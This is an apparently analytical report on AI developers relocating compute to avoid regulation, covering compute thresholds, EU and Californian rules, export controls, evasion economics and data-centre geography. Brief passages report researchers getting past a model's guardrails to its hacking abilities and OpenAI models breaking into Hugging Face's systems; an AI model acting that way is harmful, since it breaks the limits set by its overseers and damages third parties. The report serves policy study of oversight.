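# Relocating AI Development to Avoid Oversight, and How Far It Can Be Detected

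## AI development rules and what ties them to a place

A company that builds AI models can avoid some oversight by moving part of the work, usually the computing, to a country with weaker rules or weaker enforcement. Choosing a country for that reason is called jurisdictional arbitrage, and it has long been common in tax and shipping. Choosing a supplier or building that authorities watch less closely, perhaps in the same country, is called infrastructural arbitrage. Both are possible because states make the rules, while chips, cloud contracts and researchers cross borders. A developer may be based in one country (the home country), run its chips in another (the host country) and have customers in a third.

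Two bodies of law matter here. Safety rules require developers to test their models, disclose information about them or secure them. Export controls limit who may receive certain goods or technology, above all advanced AI chips. Most documented cases of moving AI work or hardware to get around a rule concern export controls. They are useful evidence of what can move and what authorities can detect, but a buyer seeking chips it is barred from buying is in a different position from a lab that wants to avoid filing a safety report.

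### How training uses chips and electricity

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts with random weights. Software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on selected examples and on tasks where software scores its answers. The result is a file that the developer can copy to other data centres to serve customers, so training and use can happen in different countries.

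Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By this rule, its training took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

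The H100, an Nvidia chip that is still the field's standard unit for counting computing power, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At this rate, one H100 would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 would need about a month. The chips must share their results at every step, so developers usually put them close together in purpose-built buildings and connect them with very fast links.

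Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to roughly a kilowatt per chip, so a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts (MW), the average demand of some 8,000 American homes. The ratio is not fixed. Newer chips do more per watt, and the same 10 MW can therefore supply more H100-equivalents than it did in 2023. On the H100 figures, the amounts of compute that appear in current rules translate as follows:

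| Training compute | Where the figure appears | 10,000 H100s (about 10 MW) | 100,000 H100s (about 100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU criterion for a "general-purpose" model | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | 9½ months | 29 days |

Regulators chose compute for practical reasons. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the operations can be counted. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect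 proxy for capability. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that additional training that uses little compute can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold, so a threshold is useful for screening models but does not define risk.

When developers relocate, the weak point in the rules is measuring compute. The EU, UK and US arrangements that Ansari reviewed all depend on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none includes an independent technical way to check them. EU regulators have no instrument that counts operations in a data centre, whether it is in Frankfurt or Johor.

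### The rules as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act ties its heaviest obligations to a compute threshold. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of knowing that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

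The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to start with informal compliance talks, and that its further measures include withdrawing a model from the market.

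California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The statute defines a frontier developer by what it trains and how much compute it uses, regardless of where the chips are. New York has also passed frontier-model legislation. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 on a draft federal bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

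US chip export controls instead depend on the product, its destination and its recipient. They apply regardless of whether the buyer tests its models for safety. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the restricted chips by their performance and lists them, along with computers that contain them, under control numbers 3A090 and 4A090. BIS introduced the controls in October 2022 to restrict China's access, widened them a year later and has revised them since. A broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have capped chip exports country by country and controlled the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced that May that it was rescinding the rule.

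The US federal government currently has no published compute threshold for AI safety purposes. President Biden's 2023 order on AI contained one, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on capability instead. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. Officials completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to the CBS News report *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,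 2026) noted in mid-October that outsiders still did not know what range of models the framework covers.

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, Commerce took a much stricter measure. It sent the developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) links the letter to a warning that researchers had found a way past the models' guardrails to their full hacking abilities. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had no way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on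 30 June.

The letter was legally an export control, but its purpose, keeping a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, was close to that of a safety rule. BIS regularly sends such "is informed" letters to chip and equipment makers about particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, this one was new in its breadth. The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export, and to a pending bill that would give BIS power over remote access. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the weights or the code, so it is hard to say what technology the company has released. One of Anthropic's customers sued on similar grounds.

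On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the episode as proof that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is hostile to the administration, but the sequence of events supports much of its reading. In September six large companies also signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

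### Four legal hooks

A state can apply its law to a developer only if it has a recognised connection to that developer, which lawyers call a jurisdictional hook. Four such hooks matter for AI.

Territory is the most familiar tie between a rule and a place. A state governs what happens within its borders, and its officials can enter a building there, seize equipment or order the power off. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) argues that states hosting AI compute are better placed to impose their rules than states that do not, since enforcement abroad is difficult and other governments may contest it. Few states have this advantage. The paper's October 2023 survey of six large cloud providers found sites offering AI-relevant chips in 30 countries, with almost half of those sites in China and the United States.

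A state can also govern its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. It can therefore regulate a developer headquartered there and, separately, a company from that state that operates the data centre. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment value. The estimate is rough because it includes planned projects, stops in the third quarter of 2024, uses investment as a proxy for computing power, and lacks an identified operator for about half the projects. Richardson and colleagues also caution that whether a legal claim gives a state control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

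The EU ties its rules to sale in its market. Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is in the EU. The Commission can enforce this without access to the data centre, because it can fine the company or have the model withdrawn from sale. It has far less power over a developer that does not need European customers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a powerful model used only inside the laboratory may fall outside these rules, however much compute went into it.

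The remaining tie is a state's control over products made with its technology. US export law still applies to American goods when a buyer sends them on to another country. Its foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology or equipment. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can remain under US control without ever entering the United States. Knowing where the chip is afterwards is a separate problem. Ansari notes that the controls assume someone can verify the end user after the sale, but provide no way to do so.

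### A US firm that trains in Malaysia and sells in Europe

Suppose a company with its headquarters in California trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a Malaysian data centre and sells access to it in Europe. With 100,000 H100s, the run takes about two months and draws 100 MW. Each of the four ties between a rule and a place still applies to some part of this project.

| Hook | State | Rule | Effect of training in Malaysia |
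|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia | Malaysian law on the site, its electricity and its imports | Begins to apply |
| Headquarters | United States | SB 53; the voluntary federal framework | SB 53 still applies; the framework's coverage is unpublished |
| Market | European Union | AI Act duties above 10^25 FLOP | Still apply |
| Product | United States | Chip export controls | Still apply to the chips in Malaysia |

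On paper, the company has escaped very little. Its European duties depend on selling the model in Europe, and its Californian duties depend on who trained the model. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which could be before training starts for a planned run of this size. Moving the chips from Malaysia to a restricted destination requires a US licence. If an American cloud company runs the data centre, the US government can also ask that company for records.

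The move does weaken inspection. Neither American officials nor the Commission's can enter the site without Malaysia's consent, so both would have to rely on documents from the company, on the operator or on the Malaysian authorities. Any duty the United States imposed on data centres on its own soil, such as reporting large clusters, would not cover this one.

An order like the one of 12 June is the hardest case, because it is unclear whether it would bind this company. US export law covers items of American origin, items located in the United States and certain foreign products of American technology. A model whose weights were first produced in Malaysia may be none of these. The Diffusion Rule would have settled part of that question if it had remained in place. If the order did bind the company, it would need a licence for its European customers and for any Malaysian engineers with access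 to the model, so having foreign operations would make the order more burdensome.

Different states' demands can also conflict. The Commission may demand access to the model for an evaluation, while Conner lists as an unknown whether the US framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments. Moving the chips would not resolve such a conflict. The company would have to give up its European sales to escape the AI Act. It would have to move its headquarters as well as its computing to reduce US authority over the developer itself.

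## When relocation counts as arbitrage, and whether it pays

The Californian company in the last example might train in Malaysia to get a grid connection two years sooner, pay less for electricity, or deal with officials who ask fewer questions. The data centre would look the same whatever the reason, but the move is arbitrage only if the company made it to get weaker rules or lighter supervision.

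### Telling arbitrage from ordinary relocation and from breach

Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, defines regulatory arbitrage as structuring an activity to take advantage of gaps or differences in laws. The activity stays much the same while its legal treatment changes. One of her examples is Facebook, which rewrote its terms before the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. The new terms moved responsibility for 1.5 billion users' data from its Irish office to its US headquarters, where privacy law was less strict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules.

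Relocation counts as jurisdictional arbitrage if the company would have chosen a different country when both had the same AI rules and enforced them equally. If it would have chosen the same one, it moved for ordinary commercial reasons. For infrastructural arbitrage, the test is whether the company would have chosen a different supplier or building if authorities watched all of them equally closely. Companies often have mixed motives and seldom write them down, so a move will often count only partly as arbitrage.

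Whether the move is lawful is a separate question. In lawful avoidance, a company arranges its affairs so that a rule does not apply to it. This does not require relocating. For example, a developer that stops a training run just short of 10^25 FLOP avoids the EU's presumption of systemic risk. In a breach, the company breaks a rule that still applies to it. Jurisdictional arbitrage is usually lawful avoidance, because the company comes under different rules. Infrastructural arbitrage is closer to breach, because renting from a less watchful supplier rarely changes what the law requires of a company. The main gain is a lower chance that anyone notices a violation.

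Four cases show where the lines fall.

A US developer builds a data centre abroad because the utility there can connect it in one year instead of four. This is not arbitrage of AI rules, because the developer would have gone whatever those rules were. If planning law causes the delay at home, the move may be arbitrage of planning law, so a claim of arbitrage needs to specify the rule being avoided. Home regulators still lose physical access to the site, as they would if the developer had left to avoid oversight. A regulator that wants to know where large training runs take place therefore needs to find this data centre too.

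A developer that withholds a model from the EU lawfully avoids the EU's rules, but it also gives up its European customers. This is better described as withdrawal from a market than as arbitrage. Arbitrage would let the developer keep those customers while avoiding the rules, for example by serving them through an arrangement that falls outside the AI Act.

A Chinese firm that cannot import advanced Nvidia chips rents them in a Malaysian data centre. It gets much the same computing power, but the law classifies renting differently from importing. Pollman, following the legal scholar Annelise Riles, calls this categorical arbitrage. It is also jurisdictional arbitrage, because the firm places its computing where the chips may lawfully be. The arrangement can be lawful under the BIS opinions that do not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. If the firm picks a provider because that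 provider does not ask who its customers are, the firm is also engaging in infrastructural arbitrage.

A buyer breaches export controls if it tells an exporter that chips are for a company in one country when it intends to send them to another. The declaration is false wherever the buyer makes it, and choosing a transit country with lax customs only lowers the risk of discovery.

The last two cases concern export controls, not safety rules.

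### The case for moving, and the sum behind it

The argument that developers will relocate to escape oversight rests on four premises:

1. AI rules, or their enforcement, differ between places.
2. A developer can move what it needs for training.
3. The old rules do not follow it.
4. It gains more from the move than the move costs.

If all four hold, a developer that cares only about profit will move. The fourth is a matter of arithmetic. Pollman quotes the tax scholar Victor Fleischer's version of the test, in which such planning is rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. For AI development the test needs a few more terms. A move pays if

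C + D > M + N + L + pF

where C is the compliance cost that the developer avoids and D is the value of the delay it avoids. On the other side, M is the cost of moving, N the cost of any new delay that the move causes, L the profit from markets it has to leave, p the probability that an authority detects and penalises a violation, and F the size of the penalty. C and D include only burdens that the move really removes. If the developer must still file the same report from abroad, the cost of the report does not count.

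The terms have very different sizes for safety rules and export controls.

| Term | Lab avoiding a safety rule | Buyer that export law bars from advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| C + D | Tests, reports, weeks of waiting before release | The whole value of having the chips |
| M + N | Building or renting abroad, moving staff, waiting for power | Middlemen's mark-ups, rental fees, slower supply |
| L | Sales in any market the lab must leave | Often little, if the buyer sells mainly at home |
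| pF | Fines, withdrawal of the model from sale | None on a lawful route; prosecution or loss of suppliers on an unlawful one |

A hypothetical developer has a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, and would spend $20 million a year complying with the AI Act. The Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million. If the developer stayed in the European market and ignored the Act, it would save money on average only if its yearly chance of receiving that fine were below 20/300, or about 7%. If the Commission also took the model off the market, as the Act allows, a year without European sales would cost another $2 billion in revenue and lower the break-even probability to 20/2,300, or about 0.9%.

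A rule that makes a developer wait gives it a stronger reason to leave than a rule that makes it write reports. If a model would earn an extra $3 million a day and compliance delayed it by a month, D would be $90 million and the break-even probability would rise to almost 5%.

The same calculation shows how good detection needs to be. Even a small chance of discovery should deter a developer with a large lawful business to lose, but it may not deter a buyer who has no lawful way to get the chips and has far more to gain. Figures on how often smugglers get caught therefore cannot be applied directly to labs that might dodge a safety rule.

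### Objections to each premise

AI rules differ between countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Japan and Singapore rely on voluntary tools, while South Korea has a framework act. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted broad bills with mandatory obligations. Countries in the sample with more developed AI industries tend to choose voluntary approaches, although the study leaves open whether stricter rules really go with less developed industries. On this evidence, a developer looking for light regulation would do better in Japan than in Kenya, contrary to the usual picture of a regulatory haven.

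However, frontier AI rules may be converging. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state and international laws it examined share a baseline. They require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess dangerous capabilities, and take measures to reduce catastrophic risk. Nearly all also require security measures, such as protecting model weights. A developer that moves between two places with this baseline saves little. This objection is weaker for moves to countries that have no such law, and places with the same rules may enforce them differently.

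The premise that inputs can move is easiest to defend for the finished model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that developers can trivially carry a model across borders, even where the legality of training it differs from place to place. Training is harder to relocate. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), only a few countries have the computing infrastructure, energy and technical talent for frontier systems, and data centres in most others lack the necessary chips. The cost of moving varies widely between inputs, but a lax law is of no use to a developer in a country where it cannot install and power 100,000 chips.

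Pollman adds that companies cannot pick laws one at a time, because a country's AI rules come bundled with its courts, taxes, investors, workforce and appeal to executives as a place to live. Arbitrage is easiest where a company can choose one law separately from the rest, as with company registration in the United States. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* lists Tesla and SpaceX among the firms that have moved their legal seat from Delaware to Texas. The essay predicts that AI agents will loosen the bundle, because a company whose work is done largely by software depends less on where people live. It also names headquarters, shareholders and access to major markets as ties that remain.

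The claim that a developer escapes its old rules by moving is the weakest of the four. A rule based on where a model is sold or where its developer is headquartered applies wherever the developer trains. Giving the model away doesn't help either. The law firm Weil's guide, *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, explains that a model is placed on the EU market when it is first supplied there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Richardson and colleagues suggest that a state could also use its own data-centre operators abroad to check what AI companies say about their compute use.

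This coverage has two gaps. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* relays a warning that companies are likely to exploit the AI Act's geographical scope to keep serving EU customers without meeting its requirements. The other gap is models that a company uses only in-house, which became a practical question in July, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's technical report, which attributed "the broadest confirmed role" to an internal-only research model, and argues that such models may still come under the Act.

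Whether the Act covers internal use is unsettled. A memorandum by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sets out at least four readings under which it could. Under one, a foreign developer that makes an AI system available for its own use in the EU has "put it into service" there. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, and Apollo Research reads that exemption as covering pre-training and later improvement. Under any of these readings, the Act would be hard to apply to a developer that trains in Malaysia and uses the model only in its Malaysian and American offices. The premise therefore holds fairly well for the EU when models are purely internal, but not for a state whose rules depend on where the developer is headquartered.

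The main objection to arbitrage is that it can provoke reactions from people the company did not have in mind, and these may outweigh the gain. Pollman's extended example is Uber, which built a software tool, Greyball, that showed a false version of its app to officials who were investigating it. In 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, partly because Uber companies had used the tool to evade enforcement in other jurisdictions. Uber regained a licence in 2018, for a shorter term than usual, after it accepted new leadership in London and an independent board to oversee its British operations. An AI developer that deceives one regulator may likewise be penalised by another. As Pollman notes, this kind of penalty depends on the public learning what the company did, so arbitrage that goes unnoticed may escape it.

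### What governments and companies have done

The inequality holds the rules fixed, but governments respond when companies move. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this interaction as a game in several steps. A government first decides whether to regulate AI. If it does, companies comply or evade. The government then tolerates any evasion or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad. Finally, companies may leave the market. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance or when they fear that enforcement will escalate.

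Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes when several countries regulate. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage, or they may harmonise their rules. One large market may in effect set the standard for everyone, as the EU did when Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide. Or each country may insist on its own rules whatever the consequences, so that companies must build separate products. The paper's authors expect something close to this last outcome, with countries guarding their independence over matters such as computing infrastructure and cooperating where it benefits them.

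This stylised model is illustrated with examples rather than estimated from data, so it cannot predict how many firms will move. It is more useful for showing that p and F can rise after a company has committed itself. Recent events support this. The paper interprets President Trump's January 2025 order on AI as a possible invitation to move operations to the United States for its permissive rules. Seventeen months later, the US Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Light regulation may not last the years it takes to build and pay for a data centre.

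Data on where companies put computing are scarce. The closest study, *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026), concerns privacy law. It examines whether countries gain or lose data centres when they restrict the transfer of personal data abroad. Kässi and Lehdonvirta counted data centre openings in 195 countries from 2010 to 2024 and identified 63 countries that had adopted laws restricting transfers. They then took each country that adopted rules at least as strict as the GDPR's and compared the change in its openings after it first did so with the change in countries that had not yet adopted such rules or never did.

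Across all countries, data centre openings at home rose by an estimated 0.83 a year, but the standard error is 1.25, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 3.3. In countries with above-median GDP, the estimated rise is 1.2 a year, about 40% over the earlier average, and is statistically significant. In poorer countries it is close to zero. The paper also estimates that the countries with tighter laws would have had about 15% fewer data centres without those laws, but this figure deserves little weight because it relies on the imprecise estimate for all countries.

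Kässi and Lehdonvirta argue that a transfer restriction works like a quota because it requires some processing to happen inside the country, so firms build or rent data centres there even if they use less computing overall. The study found no effect on cryptocurrency data centres, which do not depend on personal data. It also found no sign that neighbouring countries gained or lost data centres, but it did not test for shifts between distant regions, such as from Europe to the United States. It counts buildings without measuring their capacity and does not separate AI training from other work.

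The design of an AI law can affect where developers do their computing. A restriction on sending residents' data abroad draws computing to the country that imposes it. But a duty that applies only to training within the country would give developers a reason to leave, because they could then avoid it. The study offers no evidence on how strong that incentive would be.

Research on polluting industries comes closer to measuring such a push. Economists distinguish a pollution haven effect, in which stricter rules shift some production abroad, from the stronger pollution haven hypothesis, in which dirty industries migrate to lax countries on a large scale, and the evidence for the effect is much better. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986, and found that net imports grew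 most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) helps to explain why the overall shift is small. Pollution control is a small part of most industries' costs, and the industries that spend most on it tend to be the hardest to move. Oversight is probably a small part of the cost of AI training too, since reports and tests cost little next to the chips. But AI training may be easier to move than a smelter, so the findings from heavy industry are only partly reassuring.

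AI companies have also threatened to leave, which is much easier than leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, as the German broadcaster DW reported. The threat may have had some influence on the negotiations, but the EU adopted the Act the following year, and OpenAI still sells its models there.

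Companies did delay or withhold some products in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. For Meta the EU figure was about 26%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases in its data to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. This is weak evidence of the Act's future effect, because its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The delays have become rarer, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. They concern sales, and don't show that any of the four companies moved its training to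 escape a European rule.

OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's plan to become a more conventional for-profit, with a $19 billion funding deal at stake, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The reported threat concerned this restructuring, not AI safety law, and a spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. In a memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025) that October, OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both its nonprofit and its new corporation in California, subject to the boards' legal duties. It must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move either one out of the state. In return, the Attorney General did not object to the restructuring. He had this leverage because OpenAI, unlike most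 AI developers, has a nonprofit with charitable assets in California, which state law puts under his supervision.

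## How far computing power, electricity and staff can move

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General restricts where it can put its headquarters, but not its computing. The company already uses one of the world's largest AI data centres, in Abilene, Texas. Chips and staff can be in different countries, but the chips need a large, reliable supply of electricity, and securing one usually causes the most delay in a move.

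### Where the chips are and who owns them

About 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The estimates rely mainly on customs records, which are informative because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports from the same data that the US share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but a smaller share of the computing power because it relies more on weaker chips.

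Epoch AI also keeps a list of 99 large AI data centres, whose computing equipment has a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1.246 GW and has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The next four are also in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 at less than 5%.

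A developer can come under current AI rules with a smaller site than this. Within a month, a 100 MW data centre full of H100s could pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues no longer consider 100 MW enough for frontier training. Far more countries could therefore host a training run that triggers the rules than could host the largest runs.

Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They also run data centres abroad, so a chip and its owner can be in different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026) found the same split along the whole supply chain in *AI supply chain country report*. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one recorded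 activity takes place there. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own companies hold one position. Liu and Turobov caution that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company is enough by itself to give a government control.

Companies that train AI models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Such a developer could move its training to another country by renting capacity there, without building anything. But it would need a provider with enough free chips in that country, and the most likely providers are the American companies it already rents from, which would still be subject to US law.

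A developer that moves abroad still depends on the chip suppliers. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2026) says chip production is limiting how fast anyone can build this year, so suppliers have little reason to seek out customers they have doubts about. Huawei is the main alternative outside American control, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

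Chips are easy to move. According to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost of a data centre. This equipment costs much the same everywhere, and operators replace it every few years. A developer that wants to move can therefore install the next generation in another country, and seldom has to ship old chips abroad.

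The location of AI computing power can change quickly. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed cloud providers in 2023 and found no site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that offered AI-relevant chips, and only one in Malaysia, where the best chip on offer dated from 2017. The survey left out private data centres, so it probably missed some capacity. Still, Epoch AI's list of large sites now includes two in the Malaysian state of Johor, and the UAE is building on a much larger scale.

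### Grid queues, on-site power and build times

A developer that wants 100 MW from the grid applies to the local utility or grid operator. Engineers there study whether existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load, and often require upgrades before connecting it. Some of the other applicants in the queue have no firm plans. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that data-centre developers drop about two-thirds of their requests for power when they have to pay to keep their place.

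New supply is also slow to arrive. By 2023 the average new power source in the United States needed five years to get a grid connection, up from under two in the early 2000s, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and users, now take more than two years to reach North American buyers, and sometimes five. Some British providers have waited ten years or more to add power to the grid. Texas connects new sources in two to three years because its grid operator lets them start before all grid upgrades are complete and cuts their output when lines become overloaded.

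Many developers avoid part of the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, known as behind-the-meter power, usually with gas turbines or engines. American developers typically need one to two years to get the equipment, but on-site power can allow a data centre to open a year or more earlier. xAI's original Colossus site in Tennessee uses turbines with a capacity of about 460 MW. On-site power costs more than grid power in most markets, however, and is hard to scale up to several gigawatts. Buyers also have to wait for turbines, since GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028. Most operators treat on-site power as a stopgap until the grid connection is ready.

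Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a large data centre takes to go from project approval to running chips in several countries. The UAE is fastest at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. The United Kingdom takes 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. These are judgements based on a limited number of finished and announced projects, and they leave out the earlier work of finding land and getting planning permission. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI's site in Abilene had its first 147 MW running within 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years after buying the land to open a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai.

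American projects move as fast as they do partly because developers can choose among fifty states with different rules on permits and on-site power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this jurisdictional arbitrage, though the rules developers avoid this way concern planning and energy, not AI models.

### What a year's delay costs, and what a fine costs

To compare locations, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW data centre with recent Nvidia chips in ten countries. They subtract costs and taxes from revenue over twelve years, then add the value of the business at the end of that period. They discount future amounts by about 6% a year after inflation, because money that arrives later is worth less. They assume that an hour on one chip initially sells for $10 and that customers use 70% of the capacity. In the model, a US data centre is worth roughly $10 billion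 over its life, and opening it a year late costs about $550 million.

Most of that loss comes from discounting. If the whole $10 billion arrives a year later, its present value falls by 10 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about $0.57 billion. The estimate therefore counts income as delayed rather than lost. A developer that lost customers because it fell behind a competitor during that year would have a larger loss than the model shows.

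| Change to a 100 MW US data centre | Loss in value over its life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| One maximum penalty under SB 53, for comparison | $1 million |

The UAE ranks first among the ten countries, about 3.5% ahead of the United States. Finland, Canada and India take the next three places, and Germany comes last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, and running a project a year faster in India would move India up to second. The baseline leaves out the war between the United States and Iran. In a prolonged war scenario with a one-year delay, more expensive construction and high insurance premiums, the UAE falls to sixth, almost 8% behind the United States.

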